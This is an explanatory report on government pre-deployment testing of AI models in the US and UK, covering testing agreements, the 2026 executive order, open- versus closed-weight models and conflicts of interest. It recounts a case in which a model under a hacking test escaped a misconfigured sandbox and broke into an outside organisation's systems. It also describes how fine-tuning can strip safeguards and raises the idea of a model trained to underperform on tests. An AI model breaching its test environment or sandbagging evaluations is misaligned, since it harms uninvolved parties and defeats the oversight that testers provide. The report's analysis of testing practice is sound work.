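# How companies take part in government AI testing, and how open-weight and closed developers differ

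## What government AI testing is, and what open and closed models are

In government AI testing, public bodies examine advanced AI models to learn what they can do and how much harm someone could cause with them. Most of the models are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The testers focus mainly on abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make chemical and biological weapons. In the United States and Britain, companies take part voluntarily. A developer gives the testers access to a model, often before its public release, and the testers report their findings to the developer, which decides what to change. A test before public release is called a *pre-deployment evaluation*. Government bodies also test models that have already been released, including foreign models whose developers have no agreement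 with them.

How a test runs depends heavily on how the developer makes the model available afterwards. A *closed* model stays with its developer, and everyone else uses it through a service. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model.

### The two main testing bodies

The American body is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move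 to White House* used that name on 12 October. The change probably follows from an executive order that has agencies write "super intelligence" instead of AI. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.

The office has kept much the same duties through its name changes. Those listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both lists cover voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign systems. The office works largely through *testing agreements*, voluntary written arrangements under which a developer gives a government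 body access to its models. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It still had no permanent legal standing then, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. It does much the same work as its American counterpart, and NIST's news page lists a joint project between the two. It is now less certain whether American developers can keep showing unreleased models to UK AISI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) includes this among the questions outsiders cannot answer about the new American rules, because the White House has not published them.

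### From the end of training to public release

A trained language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program to run them. The weights are the billions of numerical parameters that Just Security describes as the underlying system, and training sets their values. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Nearly every difference between open and closed models in testing comes from that fact.

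A government tester could already examine the model at this point, before it is finished. In the United States, the legal basis is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order provides for a framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency decides in consultation with other officials, based on a classified set of tests of cyber ability.

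Next the developer turns the raw model into a product, largely by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further after its main training. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Refusals are one of the *safeguards*, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Other safeguards sit outside the weights, such as filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring for customers who misuse the service. Someone who holds the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove the refusals, or to teach the model a skill that its developer left out.

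Two versions of a model are therefore worth testing. One is the version customers will use, with every safeguard on. The other is a *reduced-safeguard version*, a copy in which the developer has switched off or removed some or all of those safeguards. CAISI says developers frequently provide such copies.

Many developers then let a few chosen organisations use the model early. Under the order, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to these "trusted partners", and it can help choose them. The public may get the model later than the partners, although news reports tend to shorten the rule to 30 days before release.

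Open-weight and closed models begin to differ only at release. Before then, both kinds are stored on their developers' machines, and a tester needs the developer's consent to access either.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so it can add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. A government tester can open an account like any other customer, but needs the developer's help to test the model without its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, often through a *host*, a company that stores models for download or runs them for customers. Testers can then examine the model without anyone's permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists a CAISI assessment of it. According to NIST, CAISI had evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. However, the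 public gets the same access to the weights as testers do. The download includes only the safeguards built into the weights, which anyone with some skill can try to remove, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Governments can also test a model when they buy it, by which time it may have been on the market for months. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement, according to NIST.

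People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term requires more than releasing the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. Most open-weight releases don't provide enough information about the training data to meet this definition. The additional material can help testers explain why a model behaves as it does, but someone who wants to misuse the model needs only the weights.

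### Testing what a model can do, and testing whether its safeguards hold

What a model can do and how well its safeguards work are separate questions, and a result on one can be very misleading about the other. Suppose testers ask a model with its safeguards on 100 questions about weapons chemistry, and it refuses 95. They have learned that the refusals work against plain questions, but very little about how much chemistry the model could supply, because a refusal scores the same whether the model could have answered perfectly or not at all. A version with reduced safeguards might answer 80 correctly. Both results matter for a closed model, because the safeguards keep those 80 answers from the public for as long as they hold, but the 80 matters more for an open-weight model.

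DualChem, a chemistry test, measures both ability and safeguards. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it in partnership with CAISI. The test has 600 expert-written questions on realistic chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports the results. On ability, the models were right about 50% of the time, and the best model about 67%. On safeguards, the models answered most of the questions that they had flagged as possibly dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

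The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so an answer doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards failed. A good score on written questions also doesn't show that a beginner could make anything dangerous with the model's help.

Even with its safeguards removed, a model may not show everything it can do in a test. It may fail a hacking task because the testers gave it no way to run code, worded the task poorly or stopped it after ten minutes. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. If elicitation is weak, the model may be able to do much more than the test shows. This is a problem for anyone testing a model before its weights go public, because outsiders will keep trying to elicit more from it for years, using methods that did not exist at the time of the test.

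### What "voluntary" means

In the United States the government may ask for access to a model. Under section 3(c) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that this concedes little, since the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorised it. An earlier draft, which Trump dropped hours before he was due to sign it in May, was also voluntary. According to Just Security, it set a review period of 90 days instead of 30.

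The order contains no penalty for companies that decline to take part. The public cannot check whether the detailed framework that agencies wrote under the order adds one, because the White House finalised it by early August 2026 and has kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House had not said whether companies that refuse would face consequences, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions says companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces".

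Events in June 2026 suggest what might happen to a developer that loses the government's favour. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would at first go only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. OpenAI restricted the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the whole arrangement de facto involuntary licensing, citing both this restriction and the administration's withdrawal of public access to Fable, an Anthropic model. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also judged the August framework voluntary "in name only".

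A right-leaning and a left-leaning think tank agree on this. But both episodes came before the August framework, and in neither was a company reported to have refused a test. They are good evidence that the administration can delay a release through pressure, but weaker evidence that it punishes companies for not taking part. A company deciding whether to join should probably assume that it is legally free to decline and that the commercial consequences of declining are unknown.

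On the day of the order, OpenAI called for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before their release. The Decoder, in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, attributed this to both safety concerns and business interest, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded firms.

UK AISI has no legal power to demand an unreleased model either. In both countries, the developer of a closed model can withhold a version with reduced safeguards for as long as the model exists, while a developer that publishes weights can withhold access only until it publishes them.

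### Firms that develop both kinds

Many large AI companies develop both open and closed models, though people often sort companies into one group or the other. OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 but keeps those of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, private. Google lets anyone download Gemma but offers Gemini only as a service. Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of open weights, with its Llama models. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept the weights private, then released Muse Glimmer as an open-weight model in August. A closed model can also become open later. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2, which it had run as a closed service the year before.

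For testing, the important difference is therefore often between two models from the same firm. A company signs a testing agreement, but each test examines one version of one model, with its safeguards on or off. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for government review, CBS News reported. His statement does not cover gpt-oss, which a hospital or bank may well be running on its own servers.

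## Which companies take part, and in what roles

Five developers have publicly announced testing agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Other organisations take part without submitting models. Scale AI writes test questions with CAISI, and OpenMined, a non-profit, works with it on keeping data confidential during a test. Private security firms such as Irregular also test models, sometimes for the developer rather than a government. A company that says outsiders tested its model could therefore mean a government body or a private firm working for the company.

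### The developers with agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with CAISI, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The announcement did not name the earlier partners, but MeriTalk identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic.

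Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the work would include testing "Microsoft's frontier models" and assessing safeguards. Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, and her description does not clearly cover those. UK AISI had already worked with other American developers in late 2024, when it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

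Meta's position is less clear. When the May agreements came out, Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier lab now took part in voluntary testing before release. Seven weeks later, the New York Times reported that Meta was the only major American developer that did not, and that the administration had been pressing it by email to join. Meta told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon (*US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*). This does not establish that Meta later signed.

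Meta released its next model, Muse Spark 1.1, 16 days after the New York Times report. The table of contents in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) lists outside "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but not government testing. This is weak evidence about whether a government tested the model, since a developer can keep such a test confidential or mention it under another heading.

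The government's reported request came after Meta turned from open models to closed ones. When Muse Spark launched in April, Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because the only outside developers who could use it were those Meta selected for a private preview. Meta said then that it hoped to open-source later versions, so it matters whether any future Meta agreement covers those too.

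Amazon and Nvidia both develop models, but neither is among the five companies. The New York Times called Meta the only major developer missing, so it can't have counted Amazon or Nvidia as major. Whether "all the major labs" take part depends on which companies are considered major, so the names are more useful than the total.

None of the five companies on CAISI's roster is Chinese, and the roster does not include Mistral of France or Cohere of Canada. Their absence does not mean they refused to take part, and they may have agreed to tests with other governments.

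| Company | What it releases | Agreement and date | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Open and closed models | CAISI, August 2024, since renegotiated | Submits models |
| Anthropic | Closed models | CAISI, August 2024, since renegotiated | Submits models |
| Google DeepMind | Open and closed models | CAISI, 5 May 2026 | Submits models |
| Microsoft | Open and closed models | CAISI, 5 May 2026; UK AISI, announced May 2026 | Submits models |
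| xAI | Open and closed models | CAISI, 5 May 2026 | Submits models |
| Scale AI | Tests and testing services | CAISI, joint research agreement announced February 2025 | Builds tests |
| OpenMined | Privacy software | CAISI, partnership of March 2026 | Develops ways to keep data confidential |
| Meta | Open and closed models | None by 23 June 2026, when it hoped to sign soon | Unconfirmed |
| Irregular | Security tests | Private work for Meta, 2026 | Tests models for a developer |
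| Amazon | Mainly closed models | Not among CAISI's five developers of May 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Nvidia | Mainly open models | Not among CAISI's five developers of May 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Mistral, Cohere | Open and closed models | Not among CAISI's five; agreements with other governments unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | Mainly open models | Not among CAISI's five; agreements with other governments unconfirmed | CAISI has tested their released models |
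| Moonshot, Alibaba | Moonshot mainly open; Alibaba open and closed | Not among CAISI's five; agreements with other governments unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

All five developers on CAISI's roster keep the weights of their flagship models private, though four of them publish the weights of other models. The companies that rely most on open weights are not on the roster. CAISI can run any tests it chooses on a model like DeepSeek's, but it has no standing arrangement to ask the developer how the model works or to get flaws fixed before release.

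### What a developer contributes

A developer contributes the model, usually in more than one version. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 covers the company's own tests, not a government's, but it gives a good idea of which versions a developer has available. Depending on the test, Meta used up to three configurations: the model alone, without the product's filters and monitoring; the full system that customers use; and a "helpful-only" variant that had never gone through refusal training. Meta used the helpful-only variant to estimate the most the model could do on tasks the ordinary version might refuse.

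Meta had no such variant of its competitors' models when it compared Muse Spark 1.1 with them, and it used the same paid interfaces as any other customer. On some tests, including those for chemical and biological risks, it reported no results for Claude because Claude refused too often. Even with plenty of money and staff, Meta couldn't measure a closed model's ability in those subjects from the outside. A government tester without an agreement would have the same difficulty.

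Developers are also the first to test their own models. Before applying safeguards, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached its "high risk" threshold in both cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. After applying safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

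Meta's staff wrote the framework, judged whether the safeguards were good enough and decided to launch. They may have got all of it right, but Meta stood to gain from a favourable answer at every stage. A government tester has no product to sell. It can also draw on secret information about real threats, since CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings.

### Scale AI builds tests

Scale works with CAISI under a different kind of contract, a research agreement that lets the government and a company do joint research and development. The two announced it in February 2025. According to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, the idea came from conversations when the institute was new. He said the company knew how to build good tests at scale, while the government knew more about the risks and could bring the right people together. Scale asked which area of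 national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, Fenkell told FedScoop.

The result was DualChem, the 600-question test described earlier, which did not appear until autumn 2026. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The subjects include molecule design, synthesis procedures and information management.

Earlier tests mostly used obviously harmful requests. A model can pass such a test by learning to recognise a few alarming words, so passing reveals little about how it handles a request that a legitimate chemist might also make. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein. The same process can produce a useful material or a dangerous one, so the wording of the question doesn't reveal what the person wants.

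Scale compared how severely the models and human experts assessed each question's dual-use risk, and found "significant" variation. Models usually answered questions they had themselves flagged, but if their assessments of serious risk differ from a chemist's, making them refuse whatever they flag would block some harmless questions and let some dangerous ones through. A developer would probably have to improve the model's judgement of risk before stricter refusals did much good.

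All these results come from Scale. The company wanted to study the "uplift" a novice gets, meaning how much the model adds to what that person already knows. Measuring uplift would require comparing people's scores with and without a model's help. The models' own accuracy scores are more useful for comparing different models or successive versions of the same model.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Fenkell argued that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the particular questions and then score higher than their real ability justifies. That gives the government good reason to want a private test, but privacy makes outside checking harder, because a chemist who suspects that some of the 600 questions are badly written can't look at them.

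Fenkell described the work as a possible blueprint, in which Scale would build similar tests in any field the government wants and the government would analyse the results and make policy. This arrangement is attractive for a small office. The American center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. But the company that writes the questions also determines much of what the government can learn, since the scores will not reveal a danger that no question covers.

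### OpenMined works on confidentiality

CAISI and OpenMined partnered in March 2026 on evaluating AI while keeping the data involved confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

Suppose a government laboratory has 300 questions about nerve agents that it can't show to a company, and a developer has model weights that it won't copy onto a government computer. If the questions go to the developer's servers, its engineers might be able to read them. Sending the weights to the laboratory instead would require the developer to trust the government's security with its most valuable property.

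One way to deal with this is a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Both parties first inspect the program that will run inside it. The laboratory then sends in its questions and the developer sends in the model's weights, both encrypted. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases only what the parties agreed on beforehand, perhaps just the number correct.

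This secrecy limits what the testers can learn. If they get only a score of 140 out of 300, they can't see whether the model misunderstood the questions, refused them or didn't know the chemistry. They also can't easily improve their prompts and try again, which is most of elicitation. An enclave therefore suits a fixed test better than an open-ended search for what a model can do.

The problem mostly disappears for an open-weight model that is already public, because the laboratory can run its questions on a copy of the model on a computer disconnected from the network. Before release, the developer needs to keep the model's weights secret, like any other developer.

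### Irregular tests models for developers

Irregular is a security company that tests how well AI models can hack. In *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it announced that it had started working with Meta and had tested Muse Spark on two of its own sets of tasks. Atomic Tasks covers separate skills, such as standard network attack sequences, and CyScenarioBench consists of longer operations with several stages.

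Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 also includes scores on CyScenarioBench. The model completed 0.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. It solved about 90% of a set of simpler hacking puzzles that Meta had selected.

On 5 August 2026, four weeks after that report, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into another organisation's systems. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, two days later. According to the press reports that Blunt Rochester (2026) cited, the model had been attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, which involves breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. Irregular had misconfigured the test environment and left internet access open, and the model exploited a vulnerability in the other organisation's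 systems.

This was hard to predict from a score of 0.5% on long attacks, perhaps because a real organisation with one careless weakness can be an easier target than a scenario built to challenge the best models. Relaxing the precautions around the test because of the low score would still have been a serious mistake.

Irregular was working for Meta, and the senator's letter does not connect CAISI or any other government tester with the exercise. Her questions are still useful for government testing because they show how two organisations can each leave responsibility to the other. She asked who at Meta could approve running a model with fewer refusals, whether Meta's own staff had watched the test as it happened, and when Meta and Irregular had contacted each other about the breach. She also asked whether Meta had told any federal agency, and gave the company until 7 September to reply.

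A government body that hires a firm to run its test environment, or connects to one run by a developer's contractor, would benefit from first settling in writing matters such as who will confirm that the machines are cut off from the internet and who will watch the test with the authority to stop it. In Meta's case, Irregular's network mistake was enough to expose an organisation that had no part in the exercise.

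### Conflicts between the roles

Scale, which builds tests for the American government, has close ties to Meta, a developer. In June 2025, four months after Scale and the government announced their research agreement, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale. It also hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. The deal gave Meta the largest outside interest in Scale, and by the following summer the government was pressing Meta to submit its models.

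A developer in this position could get hold of the questions and train its model on them. Critics have alleged that Meta did something similar with Llama 4, including benchmark answers in its training data, supposedly to make the model look more capable. On a test like DualChem, a developer would want a low score, because a high one suggests that the model is good at dangerous chemistry. It might therefore train the model to refuse those 600 questions or get them wrong, while leaving its other chemistry alone, which would make the model look safer than it was.

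Nothing in FedScoop's account suggests that Meta has seen DualChem. Several measures also make it harder for Scale to steer the test towards a convenient subject or present the findings too favourably. The government chose the subject, and CAISI's staff worked alongside Scale's researchers. Scale says that the questions are new and withheld from developers, and that the government interprets the results.

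They do less to keep the questions from a part-owner of the company that wrote them. That would take rules about who inside Scale can open the files. FedScoop mentions none, though Scale may well have them. CAISI could also check for leaks itself by having other experts write a few dozen new questions of similar difficulty, keeping them from Scale, and comparing each model's results on the old and new sets. If one developer's models refused the old questions far more often than the new ones, that developer would need to explain the difference.

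The overlap already affects what Meta publishes about its own models. According to TRAILS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model*, Meta's scientists tested Muse Spark's behaviour under simulated pressure before its release, using PropensityBench, which University of Maryland researchers had developed with Scale and others. In its report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta listed FORTRESS, a test that Scale released in 2025, under "Third-Party Red Teaming". Muse Spark 1.1's risk score of 12.3 was the lowest of the five models listed; GPT-5.5 scored 16.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.8.

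That result may be sound. Meta also reported that Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GPT-5.5 for the best score on StrongREJECT, another test of whether users can talk a model into breaking its rules. But "third-party" suggests to most readers that the outsider has no stake in the result, and Meta had bought nearly half of the company behind the earlier test. Assessing a claim of outside testing requires finding out who wrote the questions, who ran them, and who owns those firms.

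Even without shared ownership, testing firms that work for developers need the developers' cooperation to stay in business. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, but AP pointed out that AI companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. A firm that publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model. Developers can also refuse CAISI under a voluntary scheme, but CAISI doesn't depend on them for income.

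Conflicts of interest also arise in hiring, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that make them. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days in spring 2026. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post, which is the usual protection against a financial conflict but doesn't address concerns about past employment.

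His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November CAISI still had no permanent director. Excluding everyone who recently worked at a developer would leave the center with very few candidates. A more workable rule might keep former employees away from tests of their old company's models for a year or two, although that would be awkward for a director, who oversees every test.

Companies that submit models also have access to the officials who set the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the firms expected at a closed White House meeting about the August 2026 framework, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Officials would struggle to write sensible rules without talking to developers, but these companies compete with one another and with the publishers of open-weight models, and each has an interest in what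 the rules cover.

The government's interests can also conflict, because it tests AI systems, buys them and has disputes with their makers. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Two lawsuits were still under way in May, when CAISI confirmed that it had renegotiated its earlier testing partnerships. Anthropic was therefore giving CAISI early access to its models while fighting another part of the government in court.

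CAISI lets evaluators from other agencies join its tests, and it gets regular feedback from the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts. Outside participation brings in knowledge that a small office lacks and makes it harder for one official to suppress a finding. It also means more of the government may learn the test results, which a company in Anthropic's position has reason to consider before it hands over a model with the safeguards removed.

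## Which models the American framework covers

The American scheme for reviewing AI models before release reportedly covers only the most capable closed models. It rests on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which is public, and a framework that agencies finished in August. Only the framework defines a covered frontier model, and the White House has not published it. Outsiders know the definition only from journalists whose sources attended or heard about official briefings, so the exact wording may differ from their accounts.

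### What the executive order requires

Most of the order is about protecting computer networks. Section 2 of the text printed in the Federal Register directs agencies to strengthen the government's own systems and to form a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also requires guidance that helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government therefore wants the strongest models partly so that defenders can use them.

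Section 3, which covers the models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process sets the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus would not cross a threshold based on cyber tests alone.

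The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners, the organisations that get it before the public. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 20 October, the government can have it from 1 September, though it could also have access for only a week. The May draft set the limit at 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials the agencies must consult.

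The order does not define "trusted partners" either, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes. The order's stated purpose for early access is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which suggests partners such as banks and power utilities. In August, it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. If UK AISI counted as a trusted partner, a developer following the order's sequence would give it a model only after the American review period.

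The order bars compulsory licensing but does not limit the government's other powers. Anthropic's Fable was withdrawn ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, according to the Center for American Progress. The framework is supposed to protect a developer's confidential information and intellectual property, but Section 5 prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer whose model leaked during a review would have to sue under a contract or another law.

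A month after the order, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The reported definition makes overly narrow criteria a real concern.

### The definition in the August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had met its deadline. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so outside observers had expected to see details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, but they did not get any. Sam Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. In October Conner still considered the framework's coverage an open question.

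The fullest account of the definition is in Axios' *Scoop*, which drew on several people briefed on the White House meetings. A covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It also contains a clause that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

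Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, gave a slightly different version. His sources described the covered models as closed American models with state-of-the-art capabilities "in cybersecurity and hacking", as measured by benchmarks. Both accounts may be paraphrases of the same text, but the wording Axios reported could cover a closed model whose main danger is in biology, while the Journal's would exclude it.

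"State-of-the-art" is also a relative term. If a new model can break into 40 of 100 practice networks and its best rival manages 42, most people would call the new model state of the art. If the best model manages 90 a year later, another new model that scores 40 is far behind, even though it can break into as many networks as the first one could. A fixed threshold would treat both models alike. The classified benchmark may well contain a fixed score, but the public accounts don't explain how that score relates to the definition's wording.

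A developer therefore can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. Latham & Watkins advised companies building models with significant cyber abilities to expect that they would need to ask the government. Ramkumar's sources thought the White House and the developers might also disagree about what counts as state of the art. The order provides no appeal. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking, among other things, how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

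### Custody and timing

Under the reported rules, a model under review would stay in a high-security environment, detailed logs would record who used it, and employees would have only limited access. Axios did not say whose employees these were, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, understood them to include the developer's own staff.

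If she is right, taking part could put a developer at a disadvantage regardless of the test results. AI companies use their unreleased models internally, and a developer that submitted one might have to restrict that use for up to 30 days, while a competitor that declined could carry on. The same rule would also give the government some influence over internal use, which many earlier governance proposals had missed, as Nolan noted.

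Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Results from a nearly finished model are more likely to apply to the released product than results from an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, because later training can add abilities or change how the model responds to dangerous requests. However, a late test leaves little time to act. If testers find a serious weakness on day 25 of a 30-day review, the developer has five days to fix it before the planned release to partners. The order does let developers ask whether a model is covered while it is still under development.

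Several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it. A company may therefore have to satisfy officials with different concerns, without a published rule on who decides when they disagree.

### Who helped to write the framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies most likely to have covered models, saw a draft and gave the administration joint feedback. According to Politico, as relayed by Campus Technology, they argued that developers should be free to continue A/B testing during development, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of people and compares the results. If those groups include ordinary customers, some of the public could use a version of a model before the government has reviewed it.

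A wider group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia, attended a briefing on 4 August, after the framework was finished. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also listed Microsoft as attending. Nolan wrote that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology noted that the White House had not announced any agreement. Attendance is therefore weak evidence that a company has committed to submitting models.

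Companies that weren't invited did not know what was in the framework, and some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source laboratories feared the framework would entrench the large closed developers, because customers might prefer models that seemed "government-approved". For example, a small developer could lose a hospital contract to a competitor that can point to a federal review, even if the small developer's model is just as safe.

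Exemption also spares these firms the delay and the custody rules. Their complaint is still reasonable, because a company can't weigh the benefits of review against the drawbacks unless it knows what the review involves and whether it is eligible. The government could address much of this complaint without revealing any test questions by publishing the eligibility rules and letting any developer ask for a review.

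Nvidia, which publishes many open-weight models, had better access than the small laboratories. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the briefing. She did not report that these meetings led to the exemption.

### Whether the framework now includes open models

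According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the 4 August briefing that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. On 12 August, WIRED reported that the framework would cover open models once they reached frontier capability. This condition set no date, and "frontier" is no easier to measure than "state-of-the-art".

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had made this change. The administration's announced work with AI companies was by then on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate voluntary agreement under which companies set up internal controls and hire outside auditors. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* listed Meta and Nvidia among the companies at a meeting to set the accord's deadlines. Signing the accord does not make a company's models covered frontier models.

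Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian control, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill had not become law.

The lack of an announcement is only moderate evidence that open models are still exempt, because the White House could amend the unpublished framework without telling outsiders. A developer about to publish the weights of a very capable model would be wise to ask the government rather than rely on press reports from August.

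The exemption is also becoming more important. Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model in early December, and Nvidia planned to expand its Nemotron family of open models, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relayed a CNBC report.

### How the framework differs from CAISI's agreements

CAISI's testing agreements run alongside the framework. Each agreement is with a company and can apply to many of its models, whereas the framework applies to individual models that meet the definition. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after public release. The framework's access period comes entirely before release.

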